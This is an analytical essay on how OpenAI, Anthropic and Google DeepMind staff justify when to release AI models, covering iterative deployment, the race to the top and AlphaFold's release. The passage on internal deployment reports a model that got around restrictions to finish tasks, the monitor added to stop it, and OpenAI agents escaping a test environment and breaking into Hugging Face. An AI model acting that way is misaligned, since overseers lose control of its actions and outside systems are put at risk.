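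Altman wrote that shorter timelines to AGI were more likely to bring a slow takeoff "due to less of a compute overhang", and that they seemed to make coordination easier. The forum post *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* makes the argument more carefully. It accepts that a long wait followed by a slow takeoff would be safer still, since people would have more time to prepare for the same gradual change. It argues for hurrying only because a slow takeoff becomes less likely the longer everyone waits. The post also suggests that today's leading companies may find it easier to coordinate than the companies and states that would replace them if they slowed down.

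Brockman made a similar point in 2023. According to *A great talk for AI noobs according to an AI noob*, a listener's summary of his TED talk, he thought that going full speed ahead at least avoids a "capability overhang", which would be even more dangerous. The phrase can mean unused computing power, or abilities that models already have but nobody has yet put to use. Training a large model uses up spare chips whether or not the lab releases it, so an overhang of chips is a reason to train a model sooner but little reason to release it. Only the worry about unused abilities, which is close to Schulman's idea of potential energy, is a reason to put models in people's hands.

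The main objection is that OpenAI itself was seeking more chips. In early 2024 the Wall Street Journal reported that Altman was in talks to raise up to $7 trillion to build them. Obsolete's *Sam Altman's Chip Ambitions Undercut OpenAI's Safety Strategy* argued that this contradicted what he had written less than a year before. Someone who fears a large supply of computing power that a better method could exploit should not be trying to enlarge that supply. The sum was never realistic, but Obsolete estimated that even 1% of it would have nearly doubled annual spending on chip-making equipment. In a talk that Versolexis transcribed, Brockman also recalled answering "All of it" when his team asked, after ChatGPT launched, how much computing power they should buy.

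New chips can create an overhang even if labs use them as soon as they arrive, because labs can reassign them. After a breakthrough, a lab could move chips from answering ChatGPT users to training, or use them to run thousands of copies of the new system. A defender could reply that chips already in use create no overhang, and OpenAI's shortage of computing power gives that reply some support. Brockman told Stratechery in 2026 that the company was badly short of it, and that Astra was its first model trained on more than 100,000 GPUs, the chips most labs use for AI. But the original argument also assumed that the supply of chips would grow while labs waited, whatever they did. A lab that is working to increase the supply can't very well cite that growth as its reason to hurry.

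Obsolete wrote that it would be good to hear from Altman if he had changed his mind about overhangs. The March 2025 article argues for gradual progress without mentioning overhangs.

### The argument over GPT-2 in March 2025

That article attributed OpenAI's caution over GPT-2 in 2019 to the company's old belief that AGI would arrive in one leap. It presented iterative deployment as the result of giving up that belief.

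Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, objected on X within days. He praised most of OpenAI's article but said its account of GPT-2 was wrong. He had been closely involved in the release and called it "100% consistent" with iterative deployment, because OpenAI had released the model in increments and shared lessons at each step. He said that many security experts had thanked the company for its caution at the time, and that none of that caution had depended on thinking of AGI as discontinuous. Nolan (2025) reported the dispute for Fortune in *OpenAI's ex-policy lead accuses the company of 'rewriting' its AI safety history*.

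He cared about the history because he thought OpenAI was using it to set up a burden of proof in which concerns are alarmist and people need overwhelming evidence of imminent danger before they act on them, and "otherwise, just keep shipping". He called this a very dangerous mentality for advanced AI. He wrote that if he still worked at OpenAI, he would be asking what the company hoped to achieve by "pooh-poohing caution in such a lopsided way". OpenAI did not respond to Fortune's request for comment.

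Brundage objected to the idea that the doctrine favours release unless somebody can prove danger, not to iterative deployment itself. He was first author of the 2022 article, and while at OpenAI he had explained how the company prepared each model for release in the SuperDataScience podcast episode *A.I. Policy at OpenAI*.

He was mostly right about the history, as his 2019 remarks about a gradual world suggest. But "100% consistent" is an overstatement. In February 2019 OpenAI had not promised to release the larger versions. Iterative deployment also depends centrally on learning from use, and OpenAI could learn this way only indirectly from a model whose weights it had published.

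The article answers Brundage's warning about the burden of proof for safeguards, but not for decisions about release. It says that the best time to act is before risks fully materialise, and that OpenAI tries to develop safeguards even for risks that are far from causing harm, so by its account the company does not wait for overwhelming evidence before building them. It says much less about delaying a release on early and uncertain evidence, as OpenAI did in 2019, and it presents its only example of such a delay as a mistake.

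OpenAI also seems to have softened the passage. Mowshowitz quotes a version that describes the level of caution as "disproportionate" to the apparent power of the systems, but the current version uses "outsized" instead. Mowshowitz accepted iterative deployment for the models of the time, as long as the lab used it partly to work out when to stop. He thought the concerns about GPT-2 looked silly only in hindsight, because nobody knew in advance what a full release would do. He argued that if people remember only that OpenAI looked foolish, they will respond too late when a model really is dangerous.

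Other critics objected to the doctrine itself. Robert Trager, co-director of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, told Nolan that iterative deployment works best when a company releases very often and changes little each time. He was not convinced that OpenAI's future systems would differ so little. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit focused on AI risks, said that gradual release may expose the world to harmful capabilities before a lab has dealt with them, and called the approach "reckless experimenting on the public". The psychologist Gary Marcus called the article marketing and an excuse for releasing models without proper testing.

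Trager's criticism is the most useful of these because it gives a condition that people can check. Marcus's is weaker, since OpenAI does test its models before release. The 2025 article claims that testing will miss things, which the 2022 findings support, but it never claims that release can replace testing.

### Sora 2 and the staff who had doubts

In autumn 2025 OpenAI released Sora 2, a video generator, and a social app where people could scroll through short AI-made videos and put themselves and their friends in them. Altman's launch message, which *Sora and The Big Bright Screen Slop Machine* reproduces, was mostly about fun and creativity. He thought the launch might be a "ChatGPT for creativity" moment.

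Bill Peebles, the head of Sora, said in Sequoia Capital's podcast interview *OpenAI Sora 2 Team* that OpenAI released technology iteratively to avoid "dropping bombshells on the world" after a research breakthrough. He thought that Sora 2 was to video what GPT-3.5 had been to text, and that society should start working out the rules now. He expected that people would one day have digital copies of themselves inside Sora, doing tasks and reporting back.

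This is the official doctrine almost word for word, including the hope that society and technology will "co-evolve". But any product can prepare the world for a stronger one later, so the argument would justify releasing nearly anything. It gives a reason to show people realistic AI video before it improves further, but no reason to show it in an endless feed.

Some OpenAI researchers were uneasy about the feed, and TechCrunch collected their posts in *OpenAI staff grapples with the company's social media push*. John Hallman, who worked on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a model, wrote that "AI-based feeds are scary." He admitted feeling some concern when he first learned of the release, but thought the team had done the best job it possibly could. Boaz Barak, a Harvard professor who also worked at OpenAI, replied that he felt "a similar mix of worry and excitement".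 He wrote that Sora 2 was technically amazing, but that it was too early for OpenAI to congratulate itself on avoiding the problems of deepfakes and other social media apps. According to *I've fallen into Sora's slippery slop*, he also observed that there is a limit to what anyone can know before people use a product in the real world, a point OpenAI had made in nearly the same words in April 2023.

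Hallman and Barak both criticised this kind of product and then gave their colleagues credit, and neither said that OpenAI should have waited. Their posts are good evidence that staff could voice mild doubts in public, but not that those doubts affected the launch. Hallman's wording suggests that he heard about the decision after others had made it. Barak is right that prior knowledge has limits, but that would be just as true of a product that OpenAI should never have released.

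Peebles said the Sora app reached a million downloads in under five days, faster than ChatGPT, even though people needed an invitation to use it, TIME reported. In early October, Sora clips that appeared to show police pepper-spraying antifa protesters spread on social media. Millions of users shared them believing they were real, even though some still carried Sora's watermark, according to NewsGuard figures in The Decoder's *The long-predicted deepfake dystopia has arrived with Sora 2*. No test with a few hundred people would have shown that, so the doctrine's premise was right, but the public was misled in the process. OpenAI could change what Sora would generate next, but it could not recall clips that people had already copied to other sites.

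Altman changed the rules within days, so that copyright holders would have to opt in before Sora could use their characters, where before they had to opt out. Michigan Public (2025) quotes him telling users to "expect a very high rate of change from us". But OpenAI hardly needed a release to learn that film studios would object. Disney and Universal had sued Midjourney, which makes an AI image generator, that June, and the Wall Street Journal had reported OpenAI's opt-out plan before the launch. A quick reversal like this can come from a company learning from use, as iterative deployment intends, or from a company testing how much it can get away with.

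Steven Adler, who co-wrote the 2022 article, thought people had been too quick to decide that fears about AI and elections were overblown. OpenAI had released GPT-4o's image generator only after the 2024 US election, and people had promptly used it for propaganda. If he is right, a period without harm after a release can mislead a lab, because the harm may depend on an event that hasn't happened yet.

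By September 2026 OpenAI had cancelled Sora. Brockman told Stratechery that the technology was amazing but that the company could not prioritize entertainment over its other work. He did not mention deepfakes or say whether society had worked out the rules Peebles had hoped for.

### Rivals, and models that only the lab can use

A release also affects other labs. Mowshowitz called ChatGPT a "starting gun" that set off a huge increase in AI use and spending. He added that rivals can learn from a model by studying its output, and that if one lab releases models as soon as they are ready, others may start doing the same. In his 2023 essay, Altman had named "accelerating an unsafe race" as one of the harms that might lead OpenAI to change its plans.

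The 2025 article gives a partial answer. It describes ChatGPT's release as a Rorschach test, which people saw as harmful or helpful depending on whether they expected AI to progress in leaps. Mowshowitz replied that the race had little to do with that question, and he seems right. Even if each model is only slightly better than the last, a race brings them out faster and leaves institutions less time to adjust, which is a serious problem for a doctrine meant to give them time. OpenAI's best defence is that it did not foresee the response, and that another lab might well have released something similar soon afterwards. OpenAI also does not always move first. Meta announced Vibes, its own feed of AI videos, shortly before OpenAI announced Sora's.

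Releasing early and often achieves less when a lab uses a model long before the public does. OpenAI had GPT-4 for about seven months before releasing it, and spent much of that time on safety. Such a delay matters more when the model can help build its successor. In September 2026, Fortune (2026) reported, from OpenAI's own figures, that the number of experiments per researcher was at its highest since the company began counting in January 2025, and that AI agents had taken over much of the work of solving researchers' technical problems. OpenAI stressed that people still set the priorities, and that more than half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours had needed at least one human intervention. Even so, the public may be adjusting to one model while the lab uses a much better one to develop the next.

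OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) applied the term "iterative deployment" to this kind of internal use. OpenAI had given some of its staff limited access to a model that could work by itself for very long periods. The model sometimes got around restrictions to finish a task, which the company's tests had not predicted. OpenAI paused access and used the incidents to build new tests. It also trained the model to keep to its instructions for longer, and added a monitor that follows a whole sequence of actions and can stop it. When staff replayed some of the earlier incidents, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad behaviour, and what they missed was minor. OpenAI then restored limited access, and reported no serious evasion of the safeguards in the weeks that followed.

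Internal deployment taught OpenAI's staff about the model, and it was much less risky than finding the same faults after a public launch. But politicians, employers and schools can't adjust to a model they have never seen, so it doesn't help with the other half of the original argument, which was about giving society time to adapt. It also doesn't confine the risk to the company. In 2026, OpenAI's AI agents escaped from a restricted test environment and broke into Hugging Face.

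Stratechery's interviewer asked Brockman why OpenAI had not used its own models to check that environment beforehand. Brockman said the company had started building a more secure one early in the year. He also argued that when labs restrict access to models with strong hacking skills, defenders lose time they could have spent on repairs. He called the period before attackers get the same abilities the "Defender's Window". This argument reasonably extends the case for early release and is close to Anthropic's reason for giving Mythos Preview to software companies, but it doesn't answer the interviewer's question, because OpenAI already had access to its own models. Brockman added that the company had since moved a quarter of its production engineers to securing its own systems, and that safety, security and alignment were becoming "almost the bottleneck to development".

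## How did Anthropic staff argue that competing at the frontier makes rivals safer?

Altman had worried that OpenAI might speed up an unsafe race. Anthropic's founders expected other labs to race whatever Anthropic did, and argued that a careful company could use the competition to make the others more careful too. Dario Amodei has defended this idea, the "race to the top", in interviews and essays since 2023, though the strength of his claims for it has varied.

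### Why found a rival lab?

Amodei first had to explain why people worried about AI should build more of it. In March 2023 Anthropic wrote that its researchers needed large models to learn how safety methods change as models grow, and to produce convincing evidence if such models turned out to be very dangerous. Later that year Amodei gave Patel an example in *Dario Amodei (Anthropic CEO)*. In 2018 he and his colleagues at OpenAI had written about training models through debate, in which two models argue and a person judges between them. When people tried this, the models could not argue coherently enough for anyone to judge. He said such methods were easy to come up with, and that most of the work was finding out what went wrong in practice.

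He admitted that mechanistic interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model to produce its answers, was one partial exception, because researchers had made a lot of progress in it without frontier models. But even there, he said, OpenAI had recently used powerful models to help explain weaker ones.

Amodei had already led the work on GPT-3 at OpenAI, so the need for strong models doesn't explain why he left. On the Big Technology Podcast (2025), Alex Kantrowitz suggested that the person in charge of the best models was well placed to make them safe. Amodei answered that training the models did not give him control over when OpenAI released them, how it governed itself or what it told the public. He had come to think that safety and capability were too closely connected for anyone to work on only one, so the way to influence the field was through a whole organisation's decisions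 about what to study and what to release. Leaving gave him control of those decisions at Anthropic, though he lost whatever influence he had over them at OpenAI.

In November 2023, after OpenAI's board fired Altman, it offered Amodei the chief executive's job or a merger with Anthropic, and he declined both. Dubach (2026), in *Two Anthropics*, an essay on the company's strategy, interprets the refusal as a sign that Amodei was sincere about safety, because it required a large sacrifice. That may be right, but he also turned down direct control of the rival he most wanted to influence. OpenAI was in chaos that week, so his refusal is weak evidence either way.

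### How the pressure is supposed to work

Amodei told Patel that part of Anthropic's theory of change was "paradoxically to make other organizations more like us". He has since described several ways this could happen.

Most simply, Anthropic publishes safety research and other labs use it. On the Big Technology Podcast, Amodei listed interpretability, tests for dangerous capabilities and constitutional AI, which trains a model to follow a set of written principles. He said Anthropic let others copy its interpretability work even though it sometimes brought commercial advantages. Anthropic gave up little at first, because interpretability had no commercial value for about four years, according to remarks Amodei made at the Council on Foreign Relations a few months before the podcast. Anthropic's 2023 essay says the company generally does not publish research on making models more capable,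 because it does not want to speed up progress.

That line is hard to maintain, as Amodei's career shows. He and several future Anthropic founders helped invent reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. They meant it as safety research. Amodei told Kantrowitz that it did not work well on small models, so they scaled up GPT-2 and GPT-3 to study it. The technique then spread through the industry, as the race-to-the-top argument would lead one to expect, but it also helped turn a text predictor into ChatGPT. If rivals adopt a safety method because it improves their products, it will probably speed up the AI race as well.

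Amodei argued that Anthropic can also influence rivals through recruitment. A few labs compete for a small number of researchers, and he asks people who join because of a responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down. He told Patel that Anthropic used to do this "all the time" with interpretability, and that other labs eventually noticed what they lacked and started working on it, whether or not they had cared about it before. This works only if researchers value something besides money. As evidence that they do, Amodei said that far fewer people had left Anthropic than other labs for the huge pay packages Meta was offering in 2025, which he attributed to his staff's belief in the mission. But Anthropic's revenue was growing about tenfold a year at the time, which also gave them a good financial reason to stay.

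Job candidates can only reward a lab for what they can see. Amodei conceded this in 2023 about cybersecurity, much of which a lab has to do quietly. Anthropic had published one post about its security, including a rule that no one person could access the model weights alone, but he said outsiders mostly see only the results. He hoped researchers would avoid a lab that had leaked its model, though by then someone else would already have the weights.

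Customers are the third source of pressure. Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and Dario's sister, has made this argument more fully than he has. She told students at Stanford in 2026, in an interview introduced by McDowell (2026), that most of Anthropic's revenue came from businesses, which dislike risk and don't want models that make things up. She said that safety and commerce had been "100% in alignment" until recently.

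Her brother's account of what users ask for is less encouraging. In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Dario Amodei* (November 2024), he said that most frustrations were about things like the quality of the model's code, but that a vocal minority complained that Claude refused too much or kept apologising. Those users wanted a model that was less cautious, or at least cautious in fewer places.

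A bigger problem with relying on customers is that if they will pay for a safer model, OpenAI and Google have a reason to build one whether or not Anthropic exists. Customer demand explains how Anthropic can afford to be careful better than it explains how Anthropic changes other labs. Anthropic's example adds to their incentive only if they had underestimated the demand, which is possible but hard to show.

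Customers can also punish a safety practice. The US Department of Defense wanted Anthropic to relax its bans on using Claude for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Dubach recounts that when Anthropic refused, the department declared it a supply-chain risk, and that a judge granted the company a preliminary injunction in March 2026. A rival considering the same bans would have noticed the government's reaction at least as much as the court's ruling.

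Governments can also apply pressure as regulators. Amodei wrote in November 2026 that detailed public analyses of risk improve society's oversight of AI companies. As a small example, he had told the Council on Foreign Relations that a lab using constitutional AI can tell Congress what principles it trained its model on. He also told Fridman that Anthropic had agreed to let the American and British AI safety institutes test whether its models could help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Daniela Amodei described a division of labour in which companies know how people abuse the technology, because they see it every day, and regulators know how to write enforceable rules.

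This is probably the most promising of the four kinds of pressure for practices that cost money. A law binds even companies that have no wish to copy Anthropic, while the other three work only on companies that see something to gain. But regulators who depend on a lab for information may come to depend on its judgement too.

### Shared wording, different arguments

Amodei most often talks about setting an example, which is how he told Fridman a race to the top would push other companies to do the right thing. He used nearly the same words in both 2025 interviews. He also gave this answer to Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, who had accused him of thinking that only Anthropic could build AI safely. Amodei called the accusation an outrageous lie. He told Kantrowitz that in a race to the top, "it doesn't matter who wins". Fortune (2025) reported that he contrasted this with a "race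 to the bottom", in which companies hurry to release products without minding the risks.

In his November 2026 essay, he says that the race to the top works better if Anthropic is the leading company. This is compatible with his 2025 statement if he meant in 2025 that everyone gains once all the labs have good practices, and in 2026 that a leader is better at getting the other labs to adopt them. But the 2026 claim gives Anthropic a reason to try to win, which someone who had heard only the 2025 claim would not have expected.

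Daniela Amodei did not use the phrase at Stanford. She spoke of "radical responsibility" and compared AI labs with the founders of social media companies, who she said pursued growth without thinking through what could go wrong. Her student interviewer, Gintare Zukauskaite, later explained that she had asked about safety and revenue partly because a lab that puts safety before speed may fall behind and lose its influence over other labs. Amodei's answer was about Anthropic's customers and did not mention rivals. She also said that much of Anthropic's work on things like child safety and election integrity was "not something new that we invented", and credited the safety and security teams of earlier technology companies.

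Before Anthropic existed, Jack Clark made a related argument that the field needed examples of how to handle risky research, which other labs could learn from if they wanted to. Dario Amodei's version adds that labs that ignore such examples will lose recruits and customers, a stronger prediction that is easier to test.

Chris Olah, another co-founder, is part of the argument mainly because of his research. Amodei credits him with founding mechanistic interpretability and often cites the field as an example of a practice that spread from Anthropic to its rivals.

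### Did rivals copy Anthropic?

Interpretability is a weaker example than Amodei suggests. Olah had led interpretability research at OpenAI before he left, so when OpenAI rebuilt this work, it was partly replacing people it had lost to Anthropic. Anthropic may still have made the field larger and more prestigious. The recruitment story is plausible, because a lab that wants to hire interpretability researchers needs a team for them to join. But Amodei is the main source for it, and he has not named a company that changed course after hearing from a candidate.

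The best evidence is about safety frameworks, in which labs say what they will do as their models become more dangerous. Anthropic published the first, its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), in September 2023. Governments were pressing for similar policies in the same period.

| Date | Labs | Governments |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mar 2023 | Anthropic says it plans to make development past a certain capability conditional on safety standards | |
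| Jul 2023 | | The White House announces voluntary safety commitments from seven companies |
| Sep 2023 | Anthropic publishes the RSP | |
| Oct 2023 | OpenAI says it is preparing a policy of its own | Britain asks leading labs to publish their safety policies before its summit at Bletchley Park |
| Dec 2023 | OpenAI publishes its Preparedness Framework in beta | |
| May 2024 | Google DeepMind publishes its Frontier Safety Framework on the 17th | At a summit in Seoul on the 21st, 16 companies promise to publish frameworks before the next one |
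| Feb 2025 | Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and xAI publish frameworks | The next summit takes place in Paris |

Amodei told the Council on Foreign Relations that the other companies followed within months. That is roughly right for OpenAI, which took three months, and less accurate for Google DeepMind, which took eight. It is wrong for Meta and the others that waited until February 2025. They published their policies about 17 months after Anthropic and within days of a deadline they had agreed with governments, so the deadline is the obvious explanation.

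The causes are harder to separate for OpenAI and Google DeepMind, the two closest rivals. Dubach points out that similar frameworks may reflect similar regulatory pressure, which makes the race-to-the-top argument harder to disprove than it looks. OpenAI announced its plans about five weeks after the RSP came out, but only days before the Bletchley summit. Google DeepMind published its framework four days before the Seoul summit.

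Two things count in Anthropic's favour. It announced its intention in March 2023, before any of these government initiatives, so it was not simply responding to them. Also, all three labs' frameworks named dangerous capabilities, set thresholds and attached safeguards to them, a resemblance much more specific than anything in the White House commitments. Some of that resemblance may have come from ARC Evals, an independent evaluator now called METR, which advised Anthropic on its policy and urged other labs to adopt the same approach.

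Government pressure was also partly linked to Anthropic's example. About a month after the RSP appeared, Britain published guidance ahead of the Bletchley summit that recommended "responsible capability scaling". If Anthropic helped officials decide what to ask for, some of the pressure on its rivals came indirectly from Anthropic.

Amodei gave a more modest account on the Big Technology Podcast. He said that people inside other companies were already trying to get scaling policies adopted, and that the RSP "gave those people permission" by letting them tell their leaders that Anthropic had done it. His account fits the dates well, and it implies that rivals would probably have published something eventually. Anthropic's effect was to make this happen sooner and perhaps to influence the form the policies took.

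Rivals have been much slower to copy practices that cost them sales. Anthropic held back its first Claude in 2022, and OpenAI launched ChatGPT that November. After Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview in 2026, OpenAI's Brockman argued against restricting such models. OpenAI did stagger the release of GPT-5.6 that summer, but at the US government's request.

Rivals can also influence Anthropic. Amodei told the Council on Foreign Relations that Anthropic sometimes follows other companies when they do something great. Anthropic's example can also lower standards. In February 2026 it dropped the promise to pause from its RSP, which gave rivals that had copied the policy an example of how to loosen theirs.

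### What leading costs

Amodei has acknowledged since 2023 that competing at the frontier does some harm. When Patel asked whether Anthropic was drawing physicists into AI who might later work on something less careful, Amodei replied that building frontier models had many side effects the company couldn't control. For instance, it was "causing GPUs to exist" and bidding up the price of talent. He thought much of this would have happened anyway, but admitted that some wouldn't have.

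He also told Patel what Anthropic might do once training runs cost billions of dollars. It could fall back and work with weaker models, though he doubted it would learn fast enough that way. It could stay at the frontier and accept the trade-offs, which he thought were better than they looked because of the race to the top. Or the danger might by then be serious enough for labs or governments to slow AI development, which he hoped would happen because it would spare Anthropic the choice. Anthropic stayed at the frontier, and Amodei did not publicly call for a slowdown until three years later.

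How close to the frontier a lab needs to be depends on which benefit it wants. Sam Bowman, a safety researcher at Anthropic, wrote in *The Checklist* that staying "close to the frontier" was perhaps the company's top priority for the time being, subject to safety constraints that might be very demanding. He argued that if Anthropic ran short of computing power, botched a major training run or missed an important new method, it would lose most of its opportunity to contribute. By that argument, a close second place is enough. Amodei's belief that a leader has more influence favours first place, although he adds in a footnote to his 2026 essay that the race to the top still works to some extent from behind.

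Dubach argues the opposite, that rivals have less reason to copy Anthropic as it becomes a serious competitor for their contracts. Both arguments are probably right, but about different practices. A company losing engineers or customers to the market leader will study the leader and copy practices that are popular or easy to adopt. It is less likely to copy a practice that delays its products, since the delay would help the leader stay ahead.

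He also proposes comparing how fast capabilities and safety practices spread between labs. He believes that the evidence up to May 2026 leaned towards capabilities spreading faster. This is a good test, but Dubach gives no figures for either. They would be hard to produce, because a benchmark score is much easier to compare between companies than the quality of a safety policy. Amodei's evidence is no more precise. He wrote in November 2026 that Anthropic had often given up revenue or part of its lead for the sake of its mission. Those sacrifices show that the company sometimes acted on its principles, but not how much it sped up other labs, which is the drawback he had just conceded.

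### Had Anthropic promised not to push the frontier?

This drawback matters more because some people believed Anthropic had committed to avoiding it. They say Amodei told them the company would build frontier models for research but not release anything that meaningfully advanced the state of the art. Rivals would then have no reason to speed up in response.

The documents from the time don't contain that promise, though they suggest something close to it. Amodei said on a Future of Life Institute podcast in 2022 that Anthropic shouldn't race ahead or build models far bigger than other labs', and that it should do its safety work on models reasonably close to the state of the art. In its March 2023 essay, Anthropic wrote that it began deploying Claude once the best public models had come closer to matching Claude. It also wrote that it must make every effort to keep safety research from speeding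 up the deployment of dangerous technology, but that too much caution would leave careful researchers studying systems far behind the frontier. Later in 2023, Amodei said Anthropic had been relatively responsible because it had not caused the acceleration of the previous winter.

But in a fundraising presentation that leaked in 2023, Anthropic told investors that the companies training the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be too far ahead for anyone to catch.

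The stronger claims are based on memory. Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook and an early investor in Anthropic, wrote that he had understood the company to have a commitment not to "meaningfully advance the frontier with a launch". The pseudonymous writer Gwern recalled a long conversation with Amodei in late October 2022, a month before ChatGPT's release. Gwern left it believing that Anthropic would scale up its models for research, release only second-best ones and wait for somebody else to move first. A later critic of the company reported that Nishad Singh, a former executive of the crypto exchange FTX, which had also invested early in Anthropic, had the same impression. Nobody has published a recording or a written promise from any of these conversations.

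Anthropic's first releases fitted what the investors remembered. Claude 2 could read longer documents than its competitors, but it was clearly weaker than GPT-4.

The matter became public in March 2024, when Anthropic released Claude 3. Anthropic announced that the models set "new industry benchmarks" and that the largest, Opus, outperformed its peers on most common tests. It also presented the race to the top as a hypothesis, that being at the frontier was the most effective way to steer AI towards good outcomes. Critics in the forum discussion *Anthropic AI made the right call* compared the announcement with the assurance that Moskovitz remembered, and some accused Anthropic's staff of lying about the company's plans.

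The announcement overstated how clearly Claude 3 advanced the frontier. Most of its comparisons were with the original GPT-4, which was a year old. Anthropic acknowledged in a footnote that engineers had reported higher scores for a newer version, GPT-4 Turbo, and a reader who collected the published results found that GPT-4 Turbo beat Opus on every test with scores for both. Later that month, however, Opus overtook GPT-4 Turbo on Chatbot Arena, where people compare answers without knowing which model wrote them, so Anthropic had at least caught up with OpenAI.

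Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, told critics online that he had tried to understand the company's strategy before he joined and had never come away thinking it would refuse to advance the state of the art. He remembered a looser strategy of thinking carefully about releases and improving capabilities for the sake of safety research. He said the RSP had since made the strategy more definite by letting Anthropic scale and release models within the policy's limits. About a year later, other employees reportedly said in conversation that staying behind the state of the art had been a priority for a time but never an explicit commitment.

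Hubinger's narrow point is fair. One participant in *Anthropic AI made the right call* mostly believed that senior staff had privately given people this impression, but noted that "nobody has quotes" and did not think Anthropic had broken its commitments on deployment. However, Hubinger was describing what he had inferred from outside the company, which doesn't contradict what Amodei may have told an investor in private. The RSP doesn't settle the matter either, because it tied Anthropic's progress to its own safeguards and did not mention how far ahead of its rivals the company might go. Someone who already believed in the promise could therefore read the policy without noticing a change. Gwern said he should have read it more carefully.

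Gwern also pointed out that the leaked presentation did not necessarily contradict what he had heard, because a lab could build the best models without releasing them. Others found it hard to believe that investors would put billions of dollars into a company that planned to sell an inferior product.

The most likely explanation is that Amodei did intend to stay slightly behind in 2022, described this to several people as more than a preference, and changed his mind after ChatGPT had started the race he wanted to avoid. This accounts for the similar memories, the early releases and the wording of the 2023 essay without anyone having lied. Anthropic would still be at fault for not announcing the change, since some people had invested in the company or joined it partly because they thought it would hold back. Staying behind was also hard to reconcile with the race to the top as Amodei later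 described it, because he thinks a lab that always lets others go first has less power to change its rivals.

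## How did Google DeepMind staff explain when to release and when to wait?

Demis Hassabis, who co-founded DeepMind and led it, and later Google DeepMind, until August 2026, would also have preferred a slower start than the market allowed. But he never turned this preference into a named doctrine. Google DeepMind's position comes from his interviews, some company articles and a safety policy that staff have revised three times, and these sources are not always consistent.

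### Hassabis and the laboratory

"I would advocate not moving fast and breaking things," Hassabis said in an interview that TIME published in January 2023. He was referring to an old Facebook motto that encouraged engineers to release a product first and fix its problems later. The interview took place in November 2022, a few weeks before ChatGPT came out, according to *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI in the Military* (Perrigo, 2025). Hassabis therefore held this view before he had lost any ground to ChatGPT, which makes it more credible as his own. The remark looks like a reply to OpenAI only because the article introduces the interview just after a passage on ChatGPT. Hassabis also compared some people in the field to experimentalists who "don't realize they're holding dangerous material".

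Hassabis often describes himself as a scientist. In a conversation about his career, Hassabis and Manyika (2026) discussed how he works best by forming hypotheses and testing them with experiments. He wasn't talking about releases, but the same method would suggest studying a model under controlled conditions until its makers understand it, and only then letting the public use it. OpenAI's staff also say they learn by experiment, but they count public use as part of the experiment.

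Hassabis later said that if he'd had his way, AI would have stayed in the lab for longer, while researchers did more things like AlphaFold, DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, and maybe cured cancer. Some people who shared the remark online dropped the "maybe" and claimed he had admitted that cancer would already be cured. He was expressing regret about how things went, and he didn't say what a lab should know about a model before releasing it. A lab that waits for full understanding might never release one.

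### AlphaFold, the model case

DeepMind's staff once described in detail how they had decided on a release. In *How our principles helped define AlphaFold's release*, Kavukcuoglu, Kohli and colleagues (2022) write that they realised how good AlphaFold was while preparing for the 2020 round of CASP, a contest in which teams predict protein structures that experiments have only just revealed. They asked more than 30 outside experts, in fields including biology, biosecurity, bioethics and human rights, what good and harm AlphaFold might do. An internal review committee, which met every two weeks, then endorsed a set of releases.

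Staff had considered leaving out AlphaFold's low-confidence predictions, but biologists persuaded them to publish these too, with a confidence measure for each part of a structure, so that users would know when to rely on another method. Staff were also cautious about security at first. Discussions with the experts convinced them that AlphaFold would not make it meaningfully easier to do harm with proteins, because many practical barriers remained. Many of the experts also argued for free access.

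DeepMind published its method and code on 15 July 2021. Fortune (2021) reported that Hassabis called this a first step towards keeping a pledge of "broad, free access to the scientific community". A week later DeepMind opened a free database of predicted structures with the European Bioinformatics Institute. It covered the proteins of humans and 20 other organisms, according to Cambridge Network's *DeepMind and EMBL release the most complete database of predicted 3D structures*. By September 2022 the database held over 200 million structures, and Kavukcuoglu and colleagues knew of no misuse.

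AlphaFold is good evidence that a lab can learn important things by asking people before a release, without testing the model on the public. It's a weaker precedent for waiting. The code came out about seven and a half months after the contest results, but some of that time was spent on peer review, and academics published a rival program, RoseTTAFold, on the same day. The experts also mostly advised releasing more. And AlphaFold does one job, with an agreed test of success, so a few dozen specialists could think through the main ways to abuse it. That is much harder with a chatbot, because users decide what to do with it.

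DeepMind was less open with the next version, AlphaFold 3, which also predicts how proteins interact with other molecules. Google DeepMind (2024) announced the model on 8 May 2024. It published the paper *Our approach to biosecurity for AlphaFold 3* (2024), but at first let scientists use the model only through a website with daily limits. It released the code in November, after many scientists had protested. Pushmeet Kohli, who had co-written the 2022 article, told Nature that DeepMind had to balance scientists' access against the commercial interests of Isomorphic Labs, its sister company, which develops drugs. Safety was therefore not the only reason for restricting access, even in the field where staff had their best example of careful release.

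### "Bold and responsible"

Hassabis's caution soon came under pressure from competition. DeepMind had described its own chatbot, Sparrow, in a 2022 paper but had not released it, and he was considering a private test in 2023. In an interview published on 6 February 2023, he told a Swiss newspaper that DeepMind was now working on competing with ChatGPT. He also said his "research soul" was disappointed by how inelegant the solution to language had turned out to be (Fulterer, 2023, *Deepmind founder Demis Hassabis*). His disappointment suggests another reason why DeepMind was late, since researchers may be slow to build a product on a method they find inelegant.

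The same day, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, announced the chatbot Bard and wrote that Google had to bring such systems to the world in a "bold and responsible way". Google opened Bard to the public in March. "Bold and responsible" is the nearest thing Google has to a slogan, but it can't settle a decision about release, because it covers both speed and care and staff could use it to defend a launch or a delay. Hassabis's warning was at least a reason to go slower when in doubt. In February 2025 Hassabis and James Manyika, a senior Google executive, introduced new AI principles for the company, with bold innovation and responsible development as two of the headings.

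### The late model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 and said it beat rival models by a wide margin on common tests. It did not publish a model card at the time. Ten months earlier, at the Seoul summit, Google had joined other companies in promising to report publicly on their models' capabilities and risks.

Tulsee Doshi, who led product work on Gemini, defended the company in early April. She said the model was an "experimental" release, made available in a limited way so that Google could get feedback and improve it before the full launch. She said Google had already tested it for safety and would publish the model card when the model became generally available. Google published a short card on 16 April, before the model became generally available in June.

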